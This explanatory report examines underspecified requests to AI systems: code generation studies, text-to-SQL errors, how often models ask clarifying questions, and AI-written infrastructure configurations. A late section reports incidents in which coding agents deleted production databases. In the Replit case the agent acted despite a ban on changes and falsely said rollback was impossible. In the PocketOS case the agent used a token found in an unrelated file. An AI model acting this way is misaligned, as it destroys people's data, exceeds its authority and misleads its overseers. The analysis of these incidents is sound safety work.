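*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* found a similar contrast with ten models. The researchers altered requests by deleting one requirement, replacing precise words with vaguer ones, or adding typing and formatting errors. On HumanEval, whose descriptions average 231 characters, success fell by 11.8 points after a deletion, 7.1 after vaguer wording and 1.5 after the errors. On LiveCodeBench, none of the changes lowered success by more than 0.9 points on average. Its contest problems give the same information several times,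 in the description, the limits on the input, the format rules and the worked examples. If one loses a detail, another may supply it. A single example showing that [1, 2, 2, 3] becomes [1, 3] would have settled the meaning of "duplicate".

The small average also hides changes in both directions. After the deletion of a requirement, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 LiveCodeBench problems that it had solved before, but it solved 54 that it had failed. The researchers read through those 54 and grouped them by the likely cause:

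- In 21 cases, the deleted line had apparently prompted Claude to read the input in the wrong format.
- In 19, it had suggested an unsuitable method.
- In nine, it had encouraged an optimisation that contained a bug.
- The other five were mostly without a clear explanation.

One problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network that has no loops. The right method is to double the total length of the roads and subtract the longest path through the network. Given the original description, the model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 rather than 11 on the sample. It used the correct method after the researchers deleted a line that limited road lengths to a billion. They think the large number, together with a warning elsewhere about numbers overflowing, triggered a memorised shortcut. In another problem, about exchanging currencies, changing "currency"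 to "resource" led a model to work through the exchanges in the right order. The researchers suggest that the financial word had made it trace conversions backwards out of habit.

These explanations are plausible but untested, and the study was exploratory by its own description. Its main evidence that the improvements are systematic is the 47 problems mentioned above, which each improved in at least two models and got worse in none. Chance could explain much of this. If each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random, about 58 of the 1,055 problems would have improved in two or more models under vaguer wording, and about 31 after a deletion. The actual counts were 69 and 27, including problems that got worse in another model. A control group of harmless rewordings would show how many programs change from failing to passing by chance.

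The study also gives little support for leaving the date out of a deletion request. Many of the lines removed in the study were limits on input size, which mainly affect how fast a program needs to be. The correct answer to the road problem is 11 with or without those limits, but the shop's cut-off date determines which customers are deleted.

### Who writes requests that work?

People have trouble with these tasks as well. Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, paired 242 people online. One member of each pair, the sender, read a wordy story containing a small computing task and rewrote it as a general instruction. The other, the receiver, saw only the instruction. Both then gave answers for four test inputs per task. Senders got 66% right and receivers 52%. Given the same instructions, GPT-4 got about 60% right when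 it answered directly and 46% when it wrote a Python program to produce the answers. Removing duplicates was the second hardest of the twelve tasks for senders, even though they had the full description.

Receivers whose sender was a programmer answered only 0.43 more of the four test cases correctly, on average, than other receivers. The sender's own understanding also mattered. For each additional case the sender got right, the receiver got about 0.3 more right.

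Pickering and colleagues examined 100 of the instructions. For the 45 that contained everything needed, GPT-4's programs passed an average of 3.5 of the four cases. For the 33 that contained none of it, they passed 1.3. In a second study, 95 people described harder everyday tasks, such as working out a bill with special offers, directly to GPT-4. Only 22 of 100 sampled descriptions were complete, and even for those its programs passed an average of just 0.7 of the four cases. Current models should do much better on the complete descriptions, but they would still have to guess what the others left out or ask for it.

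Beginners often blame their vocabulary when an AI system misunderstands them. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether vocabulary is the problem, using 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a few inputs with their correct outputs and described the function in words. A model then wrote code from the description, which the students could revise if the code failed.

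For each task, the researchers listed the facts that a description needed. In a task about a grocery bill, these included multiplying each price by the quantity and rounding the total to two decimal places. Students' final prompts succeeded 90% of the time when they contained every fact on the list, and 29% of the time when any were missing. The students used an early OpenAI model, but the gap persisted with newer models. GPT-4o succeeded on 86% of the complete prompts and 46% of the incomplete ones.

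Wording mattered far less. The researchers swapped technical terms for the words that students use, and vice versa, in 65 experiments. Correcting students' unconventional terms never reliably improved the results. Some substitutions made the results worse, mainly when the new word had a different technical meaning, such as "set" for a list or "print" for returning a value. Yet students who kept getting the same wrong result tended to rephrase, and most of their edits added no new fact. They eventually solved the task 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the other students.

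The 90% figure probably overstates the effect of completeness, because the researchers compiled their lists partly from prompts that had worked. But their finding agrees with the HumanEval results, in which deleting a requirement did more damage than making the wording vaguer, and typos did very little. An operator who writes "remove inactive customers" will probably gain more from adding the date than from replacing "remove" with "delete".

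### Do current agents ask or guess?

The newest model in Orchid dates from January 2025, and models have become much better at writing code since then, so the exact performance drops it reports are out of date. The underlying problem depends less on a model's age, because even a better programmer can't know which of two reasonable readings the operator wants. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini passed about 96% of the original HumanEval tasks, and each lost 9.7 points when researchers deleted a requirement. Several much weaker models lost about as much. An agent could avoid such losses by checking the project's files for the answer or asking.

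In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models ask clarifying questions. They used 419 underspecified programming problems, each with a list of questions that a programmer would need to settle, and 80 fully specified ones. A model could ask up to five questions before writing the program. When left to decide for themselves, the models asked fewer than half of the necessary questions.

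| Model | Share of necessary questions asked | Share of its questions that were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 45% |

Most of GPT-5.5's questions were good, but it asked very few and usually guessed instead. These figures may understate what the models can do, because Fang and colleagues ran them at a low reasoning setting, which gives a model less time to work through a problem. The problems were also self-contained, so the models had no project files to check for answers. The researchers also tested the coding agent Claude Code, but they ran it with a small Qwen model, so its low score is little evidence of how well Anthropic's models would do.

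Instructions make a large difference to how often a system requests clarification. In the study by Pickering and colleagues, human receivers who could ask for clarification did so for 27% of the tasks. GPT-4, which was explicitly told to give feedback on anything unclear, did so for 81%. One of its questions was whether a client had to pay for a free smoothie. More questions didn't clearly lead to better answers in either study. Programmers responded to at least one of GPT-4's points in nearly every case, while non-programmers did so in 70% of cases.

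Many tests of clarification instruct the agent to ask questions. *ClarEval* (2026) tells its agents to ask about unclear requests and not to guess. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding recent test, also tells agents to ask. It is based on 100 real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and has to question a simulated client about important details before it starts work, after which it gets no further help. The researchers then check separately whether it can answer questions about the requirements and whether its software passes every acceptance test.

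GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions and delivered working software for 67 of the 100 jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and delivered 63, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% and delivered 60. So recent agents can find out most of what a client wants when told to ask. The test doesn't measure whether they would ask without that instruction, and an operator who types only "remove inactive customers" hasn't given it. A failed job also doesn't necessarily mean the agent misunderstood, since it can know exactly what the client wants and still write a bug.

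## Can people tell when an answer from a database is wrong?

The freelance jobs in the SWE-Clar test came with acceptance tests, which show whether the software does what the client wanted. An analyst who asks a database a question rarely has such tests, because somebody who already knew last month's sales total wouldn't need to ask for it. A faulty program often crashes or shows a broken page, but a wrong query that is valid SQL runs without an error and returns a plausible number. In *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions*, Shneiderman (1978) asked "how are users to know that there is a bug?" and expected this to be the main problem in correcting database queries.

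Suppose the shop's sales manager asks, "What is our best-selling product?" The sales table has six orders.

| order_id | product | units | revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Notebook | 100 | $300 |
| 102 | Desk lamp | 6 | $240 |
| 103 | Desk lamp | 4 | $160 |
| 104 | Pen | 1 | $5 |
| 105 | Pen | 2 | $10 |
| 106 | Pen | 1 | $5 |

One query adds up the units for each product and keeps the product with the largest total:

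```sql
SELECT product
FROM sales
GROUP BY product
ORDER BY SUM(units) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The answer is the notebook, with 100 units. Another query adds up the revenue instead:

```sql
SELECT product
FROM sales
GROUP BY product
ORDER BY SUM(revenue) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

This time the answer is the desk lamp, with $400. A third query could count the orders and return the pen. A manager deciding what to restock probably wants the first query, and one deciding what to advertise may want the second. If the manager gets the wrong one, the mistake is hard to notice, because the screen shows only a product name and the shop does sell a lot of notebooks. Showing the total with its label, as in "Notebook, 100 units", would make it much easier to notice.

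As with the two ways of removing duplicates, a single test may not show the difference. Without order 101, the desk lamp would lead on both units and revenue, and the first two queries would give the same answer.

### Queries that answer a different question

In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, a paper for a workshop at the VLDB database conference, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) looked for this kind of mistake in queries that had run successfully. They wrote requests about finance, human resources and traffic collisions, and kept 236 that were feasible. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned each request into SQL, using descriptions of the columns, statistics and sample values. The researchers read every query and judged that 153 of the 236 (65%) answered a different question from the one requested. They sorted these failures into five classes.

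| Class | Share of failures | Request | What the query did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative grounding | 28% | "Severe collisions" | Picked an arbitrary cut-off of 10 injured people |
| Process reasoning | 26% | "Sustained negative balance" | Looked for any balance below zero, however brief |
| Policy grounding | 19% | "Reportable incident" | Inferred a threshold from the data instead of using the official rule |
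| Role confusion | 14% | "Most demanding job titles" | Ranked titles by how often they appeared |
| Quantitative reasoning | 13% | "Total amount paid back" | Added the loan to the instalments that repaid it |

In the last example, a $12,000 loan repaid in twelve instalments of $1,000 would appear as $24,000 paid back. Somebody who knew the loan would notice immediately, but the same mistake in a total for thousands of loans would be hard to see.

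The classes are more useful than the 65%, because some of the judgements are debatable. For "unusually large withdrawals", Mahmud and Kandogan reject a fixed limit of 10,000 and prefer a threshold of two standard deviations above the average, which is one of several conventions. For the intersections with the "highest fatality rate", they divide deaths by collisions, but a traffic planner might want deaths per passing vehicle. They found similar failure rates on questions that other people had written for BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. The agent failed 19 of 31 questions about finance and 88 of 130 that BIRD's creators had labelled challenging. However, these tests used the same agent and the same method of judging.

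Newer models probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes like the one about the loan, but a list of transactions still doesn't contain the legal reporting threshold.

### How people ask when nobody gives them the SQL

Benchmark questions are often unusually clear because of how researchers collect them. For several benchmarks, people described finished SQL queries in English, so every question was certain to be translatable into SQL. For *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026) instead collected questions from people who had a problem to solve. They gave 80 students a short description of a database about either a company's employees or scientific publications, without showing them its tables. The students then wrote questions that would help with a task such as choosing researchers to collaborate with.

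Of the 887 questions, only 36% could go into SQL as they stood. Another 49% were ambiguous, and 15% had no possible translation. The questions were also short, at just under ten words on average, and 17.5% contained language mistakes. The four most common problems were these, with some questions having more than one:

- 166 questions relied on missing context, such as "Which journal has publications that match my keywords?"
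- 139 did not specify which columns to return. "Which publications were released in 2025?" could call for titles alone or for journals too.
- 137 had a vague filter, such as "old" and "new" employees.
- 111 asked about things the database did not contain, such as readers' ratings of authors.

The totals make many of these gaps look more serious than they are. Dörschner and colleagues attribute the missing context to their own method, since a questionnaire has no access to a student's keywords. Most people who ask for publications would be happy with a list of titles. The question "What are the five top paid departments?" is more dangerous, because total pay and average pay can give different rankings, and either ranking looks plausible.

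Some students answered before the course's lectures on SQL and others answered afterwards. The share of questions that could be translated directly into SQL was almost the same in both groups, at 36.5% before the lectures and 35.6% after. This is weak evidence that training doesn't help, because about two thirds of the first group already knew something about databases, and attending lectures is different from writing queries as a job.

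A text-to-SQL system could refuse to answer impossible questions and ask for clarification of ambiguous ones. In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, could at least recognise such questions. They prepared 80 problematic questions about a cancer research database and told the model to reply "unanswerable question" when appropriate. With instructions alone, the model recognised 37% of them. Adding examples of answerable and unanswerable questions raised this to almost 80%.

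Even then, the model caught only three of the ten questions that could refer to more than one column, such as "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" EGFR is a gene, and the database has several kinds of score. The model often picked one column that fitted. GPT-4o had drafted the 80 questions for the researchers to select and edit, and the unanswerable examples came from the same set. The success rate might therefore be lower with real users' questions.

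Saxer and colleagues also tried an automatic repair step on 99 answerable questions. When the database rejected a query, the system sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction, up to three times. This eliminated the database errors but increased the number of wrong results. A repaired query can return a wrong result without warning, when the user would otherwise have seen an error message and known that the query had failed.

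### Do people who know SQL catch the mistakes?

Someone who reads SQL can inspect the generated query itself. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) compared working from generated SQL with writing it by hand. They randomly assigned 20 data analysts and graduate students with SQL skills to the two methods, ten to each. One group typed questions into a commercial tool built on GPT-4o, which showed the generated SQL and let them edit it before running it. The other group wrote their own queries in Snowflake, a database platform. Both groups were given the same 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark about books, geography and US legislators, with hints that named the relevant columns.

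The group with the AI tool spent an average of about seven minutes on each question, 31% less than the other group, which spent ten and a half. But the AI group answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the other group.

| Outcome | AI tool | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, with a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
| Wrong, with an error | 11 | 12 |
| Wrong, with an empty result | 5 | 2 |
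| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, could not be classified | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

Nearly half of the difference in correct answers came from missing answers, almost all from one participant for whom the tool kept timing out. The two groups' totals for plausible wrong answers were much closer, at 34 and 26. With only 20 participants, chance could explain the whole difference in accuracy (p = 0.08). The data are consistent with the tool making people anywhere from 39 percentage points less accurate to 2 points more accurate. The tool's users worked faster, so they still produced slightly more correct answers per hour, 4.6 compared with 4.2.

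One question was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Both numbers are believable. The query is only a few words long, but to catch the error a reader has to notice the percent sign before "Adam", which tells the database to accept any text in front of it.

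Ipeirotis and Zheng also asked participants to think aloud, and got usable recordings from four people with the tool and seven without it. Those who wrote SQL usually explored the tables first. The tool suggested tables for each question, and two of its four users mostly checked column names after receiving a query. One of them disabled part of a query to test the inner part separately. So people checked on nearly every task but still submitted many wrong answers.

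Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. In the group with the tool, 10 of the 23 tasks on which someone expressed satisfaction had wrong answers, as did 26 of 75 in the other group. Confusion was more informative, since people who voiced it got fewer tasks right with either method. The samples are small, and a remark such as "looks good" might have referred to one step, not the final answer.

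The study doesn't establish how well people catch mistakes in generated SQL, because the tool did not record its first version of each query. Users may have repaired bad queries or broken good ones. To learn how many people notice a wrong query, researchers would have to plant some. Participants also received a flat $100, so a wrong answer did not reduce their pay. An earlier version of the paper gave different accuracy figures, which Ipeirotis and Zheng withdrew because they could not trace them to graded answers.

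People make silent mistakes without AI too. About one in five answers from the group writing queries by hand in Snowflake was wrong but plausible. Ipeirotis and Zheng also cite earlier research on more than 33,000 queries by students, who routinely wrote valid SQL that did not do what they intended.

### English and query languages, 1978 to 1985

Researchers began comparing English with query languages when SQL was new. Shneiderman describes an experiment by Small and Weldon in which 20 people wrote queries in English and in a simplified version of SEQUEL, as SQL was then called. No working English system was available, so assistants in another room played the part of the computer. Participants were reliably faster in SEQUEL, and English did not make them reliably more accurate.

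Shneiderman objected that the experiment's constrained format did not measure how well people could come up with queries to solve a problem. He asked 22 students to imagine choosing which department of a store to work in, and to write questions for the store's employee database that would help them decide. Each student did this in English and, after 15 minutes of training, in SEQUEL. He counted the questions that were relevant and answerable, but no computer ran them.

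The number of valid questions did not differ significantly between English and SEQUEL, but students asked significantly more invalid ones in English. In English, 42 of the 98 questions were invalid, compared with 5 of 72 in SEQUEL. Students asked in English about the managers' personalities and whether people liked working in the department, which the database could not answer. Those who had used SEQUEL first asked an average of 0.9 invalid questions in English, compared with 2.9 for those who had not.

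Dörschner and colleagues modelled their task on Shneiderman's but found no such benefit from SQL lectures. This may be because Shneiderman's students had just worked with the same table, while people who took part twice in the newer study got a different database the second time. Knowing the particular data may help people ask answerable questions more than knowing the query language does.

Researchers at New York University then tested an actual English query system. In a laboratory study, *Natural Language for Database Queries* (1983), Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues trained people and gave them a written exam, but the computer did not run their queries. Accuracy did not differ significantly between SQL and English. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that 53% of the SQL queries and 45% of the English ones were essentially correct, and that people worked faster in English.

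The difference was much larger in practice. For *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983) hired eight people to answer real requests about the business school's alumni and their donations. Each person used both English and SQL, and half started with each. They worked on 87 tasks and submitted 1,081 queries. The researchers recorded effort and judged whether the final result solved the task, because a series of correct queries can still miss what the client wanted. People got essentially correct results on 44% of tasks in SQL and 17% in English. English queries took less typing, but people needed about 16 per task compared with 10 in SQL, so they saved no time overall.

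These results are poor evidence about current systems. The English system used about 800 grammar rules, and its users had to learn which sentences it could not handle. There was also little research to draw on. *Studies in the Evaluation of a Domain-Independent Natural Language Query System* (1984) collects experiments with about 100 people and describes them as most of the evaluations of this kind at the time. Shneiderman's finding about unanswerable questions is more relevant today because it concerns what people asked, not how a computer handled it.

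### When the reference answer is one of two

A text-to-SQL benchmark usually has one reference query for each question. BIRD's official test runs this query and the AI system's query on a fixed database and compares the results. Two different queries may happen to give the same result on that database, as with the best-selling product. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for a small database on which the two queries give different results. When the program was applied to answers that had passed the official test, the top system's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%.

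They then examined 50 of that system's disagreements with the reference queries. The AI system was mainly at fault in only 26%, and in another 10% the question had more than one fair reading. One such question asked about the "members" of a student club. The reference query counted only students whose recorded position was "Member", which excluded people with other positions, such as officers. The AI system's query included everyone in the club.

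Another question asks how many male patients had tests in certain years, later received a particular diagnosis and did not stay in hospital. One query counts patients, while the other counts examinations and so counts a patient with two examinations twice. Both return 2 on BIRD's test database. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept both readings because a hospital might want to know its workload, but the words "how many male patients" favour counting people.

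In most of the remaining disagreements, the human-written reference query was wrong. For a question about the first paying customer of the day, the reference query sorted the times from latest to earliest and returned the last customer. For another about transactions after 1 January, it included 1 January. AI systems make the same kind of silent mistake, yet these errors remained in a benchmark that researchers use to rank those systems. Benchmark scores therefore understate how often a system gives a defensible answer, and can also overstate how often its query would stay correct if the data changed. An organisation could remove some of the disagreements by writing down shared definitions of terms like "member" and "best-selling", but that would not prevent the sorting mistake.

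### People who could not query the database before

For many users, the alternative to a doubtful answer is no answer, or a wait until an analyst has time. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite a test in which people who knew little SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with NaLIR, an English query system from 2014, compared with 56 using a search page that let them narrow results by category. So even before current language models, an English interface let people answer questions they could not otherwise have put to a database.

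These users gain the most from asking in English, but they can't check the generated SQL. They often know the business, which helps them catch some errors. The shop's sales manager would probably question an answer of "pen" even without knowing that the query had counted orders. But "notebook" and "desk lamp" are both believable, and choosing between them requires knowing what the query added up.

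## What goes wrong when a conversational instruction changes a live system?

A query that wrongly names the notebook as the best-selling product leaves the database intact, and the manager can ask again. An instruction that deletes something may be impossible to undo. Many administrators therefore use a procedure that separates describing a change from making it.

### From a file to a running system

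Many administrators keep text files that describe the servers, databases and networks they want to have. Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-InfraBench*, call this style declarative, because the file gives the desired end state and a tool works out the steps. Terraform is a widely used tool of this kind. A shortened entry for the shop's test database might look like this:

```hcl
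resource "aws_db_instance" "test_orders" {
  identifier        = "shop-test-orders"
  allocated_storage = 20
}
```

To remove the database, the operator deletes these lines and asks Terraform for a plan. Terraform compares the file with the real system and with its state file, a record of the resources it manages. It then lists the changes it would make:

```text
# aws_db_instance.test_orders will be destroyed
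Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Nothing has happened to the database yet. The operator reads the list and approves it, and only then does Terraform apply the change.

The login details select a cloud account, and the state file links the name "test_orders" to one database, so together they determine the target. The plan sets the scope by listing every resource that would change. The operator then authorizes those changes by approving the plan, within the limits of what the login permits. An operator can weaken this cycle by turning off the approval step with a single option, auto-approve.

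### "Clean up the test environment"

Suppose the operator instead types "clean up the test environment" to an agent that can run commands on the shop's cloud account.

| | In the cycle | What the agent must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The login and the state file identify it | Which databases and servers belong to "the test environment", perhaps from their names |
| Scope | The plan lists each change | Whether "clean up" means deleting old files, emptying tables or removing whole servers |
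| Authority | A person approves the listed changes | Whether the request permits deletion, and whether it may use any password it finds |

The agent might find two databases, "shop-test-orders" and "shop-orders-2", and a login that works for both. The second could be a forgotten copy or the live database after last year's move to a new server. An administrator who was there for the move would know which it is, but the agent has to look for evidence, ask, or guess.

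An agent instructed in conversation can still follow the safer procedure of editing the Terraform file, producing a plan and stopping for approval. But if it has a working login, it can also change the live system without producing a plan.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. He was building an app on Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs on request, and had told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some database queries, "panicked", and ran destructive commands. It deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent apparently treated the empty results as a fault to repair, though the evidence for its reasons comes largely from messages it wrote afterwards.

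The agent was supposed to be working on a development version, but heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit at the time used one database for preview, testing and production. Lemkin hadn't realised this. According to SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible".

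The agent also told Lemkin it could not restore the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback covers database changes.

Some details vary between accounts. heise online says that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, whereas SaaStr says he spent 100 hours building before the deletion. SaaStr says he repeated the ban on changes eleven times in capital letters, but The Register quotes the remark about eleven warnings in a passage about a different problem, the agent's invention of 4,000 people. Both of these accounts say that Lemkin had forbidden unapproved changes.

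### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an agent was working on what the company's founder describes as a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a login mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

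The agent needed an access token, a string that works like a password, to delete the volume. It found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume, which held the production database, with a single command that took nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, says Railway's tokens can't be restricted, so each one can do anything. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that this one had the widest scope. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both say the token let the agent delete the volume, and that Railway's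 system did so without asking for confirmation.

They also differ about the damage, mainly because Crane's post went up about 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup because the newer ones had disappeared with the volume. Customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate off-site copies, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Any account based only on Crane's post will overstate the permanent loss.

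Railway's website let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but deletion commands that programs sent directly took effect at once. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour period to those commands.

### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

The main source for the third case is a Reddit post by the developer of a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the developer was reworking pages that compare software tools. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

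The agent used Prisma, a tool that records changes to a database's structure in files called migrations. Prisma works out what the structure should be by replaying those files in a scratch copy called a shadow database, which it first empties without a confirmation prompt. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which lists differences, and gave the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma then wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated migration files. Two tables disappeared completely because they weren't in the old files.

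A command meant for previewing a change therefore destroyed the data. This is a known hazard. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's maker in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that with one address in the wrong field, planning a migration can erase a real database. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma without shadow databases, but is also admitting a problem with the company's own product.

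It is unclear whether the agent misidentified the production database or misunderstood what the option does. The developer had partial backups and recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July. One report it collects gives early August, which can't be right because Antipov published on 30 July.

Other companies' models have been involved in similar losses. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity says that Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password.

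### The right command with the wrong state file

Formal commands can destroy production data too. When older versions of Prisma could not handle the state of a database, they suggested running `prisma migrate reset`, which empties the whole database. Madden says that people followed this suggestion and deleted their databases, and that agents later did the same.

Alexey Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, lost a production database in February 2026 to a command that worked as designed. His account, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how he asked Claude Code on a new laptop to add a website to an existing Terraform project while the state file was still on his old computer. With no record of the existing system, Terraform planned to create all of it again. The plan listed about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six. He noticed,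 but the agent was running without permission checks and had already started to apply the plan.

Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he also told the agent not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it, replacing the new state file with the old one, then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. Minutes earlier, the command would have removed only the duplicates, but with the old state file in place it removed the database behind his course website, including two and a half years of students' work.

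`terraform destroy` reached production because the state file had been replaced. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake created the duplicates and could not by itself have exposed production to the command. If Grigorev had reviewed a destruction plan, he would have seen the live database listed in it.

### Wording or permissions?

The four cases suggest different answers about wording but nearly the same answer about access.

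| Case | Would a more exact instruction have prevented the loss? | Would narrower access have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably not, since Lemkin had already forbidden changes | Yes, with a separate development database |
| PocketOS | Perhaps, if it had told the agent to stop at any login problem | Yes, with a token that could not delete production storage |
| Claude Opus 5 | Only if the developer had known about the shadow-database option | Yes, with a login for a test database only |
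| Grigorev | Probably not, since he had said to leave production alone, then accepted the command | Yes, with a separate cloud account for the new website |

Excessive permissions were decisive in all four cases. An instruction affects how likely an agent is to attempt a deletion, but the login determines whether the attempt can succeed. At PocketOS, choosing a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane needed the token to manage web domains, which probably required access to production. A token limited to production could still have deleted the volume unless Railway also let customers restrict which operations a token allowed.

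Conversation still contributed, because delegating the task meant that no one who understood the consequences had to type the destructive command. At Replit and PocketOS, no person chose to delete anything. Grigorev doesn't blame Claude, but he told Rootly that he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run the destroy command himself.

The harm from the deletions depended on the backups, though poor backups caused none of the deletions. Grigorev and Crane both discovered that deleting the database had also removed the backups they could see. In Grigorev's case, Amazon's cloud service still had a hidden copy and took 24 hours to restore it. Neither customer had planned on such a copy, and another provider might not keep one.

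These cases show how deletions happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often they happen. People rarely write about an agent that cleaned up a test environment correctly, and none of these accounts includes a count of the databases that people lose by typing commands themselves.

### How often are AI-written configurations right?

Researchers have measured a related ability, how well AI systems write configurations for people to apply. In 2024 GPT-4 produced correct Terraform on its first attempt for 19% of tasks, compared with 87% for Python, according to *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026). Later tests count separately how many configurations the infrastructure tool accepts and how many do what the operator wanted.

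Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, had six models write files for 153 cloud systems and attempted a real deployment of each one. Tarasova and colleagues had models edit existing cloud projects. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. A controller repeats a cycle called a scan, in which it reads sensors, calculates and sets outputs. The researchers checked the outputs after every scan.

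| Test | Accepted by the tools | Did what the test required |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, six models | 21–30% deployed at the first attempt, over 90% within 25 attempts | 25% had every required resource and setting |
| Tarasova and colleagues, best of 20 models | 100% fitted into the project | 34% passed all tests |
| *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, eight models | 84% compiled | 72% behaved correctly |

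The two cloud tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their low scores are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between the columns is more informative. In Zhang and colleagues' study, error messages and hints from an engineer helped the models produce files that the cloud service would accept. But a file that creates the wrong kind of database can deploy without an error, which leaves the model no error message to work from. An engineer separately wrote the list of required resources and settings for a sample of 51 tasks, so some mismatches may also reflect details that the requests left open.

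Only 8% of the deployable files in that study passed every applicable security check, although models passed 75% of the individual checks on average. These figures are compatible because a file with a 75% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would pass all ten about 6% of the time.

In the October 2026 controller test, about one in seven of the programs that compiled still misbehaved. A method that generates tests and repairs programs when they fail raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%. Checking every output may still miss problems that appear only when the machine moves, so *PLCWorld* (2026) connects AI-written programs to a simulated plant, where each output changes the equipment's position and what it can do next.

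Some failures are sensible responses to an incomplete request. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), 85% of GPT-5.4's files were valid, but Terraform could produce a plan for only 62% of all its files, compared with 71% for Claude Opus 4. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 planning failures happened because the file left a value for the operator to fill in. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing when a request omitted an email address for notifications. An operator can supply a missing address in a few seconds. If the model invented a plausible one instead, the file would pass validation and the shop's alerts would go to a stranger.

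Network configurations can also be partly right. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) compared two systems that turn plain-language requests into router commands. They got the syntax fully right in 57% and 42% of cases. Some of the other configurations were aimed at the right goal but left out necessary steps. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) found that models often proposed partial or unsafe repairs and performed worse in large networks. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) therefore judges a configuration by the routing table it produces, which is the router's list of the networks it can reach. If a router should know four networks but has three of them and one wrong entry, the configuration scores three out of five, even if the router accepted every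 command.

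## What record remains of who asked for what, and why?

The list of networks a router can reach shows the effect of a configuration change, but not who asked for the change or why. To find that out, an auditor usually checks version control, database logs and approval records.

### What the usual records establish

Suppose the shop keeps its nightly clean-up script in Git, the most widely used version control system. Git stores each change as a commit, with a header such as this:

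```text
commit 4f1c2a9
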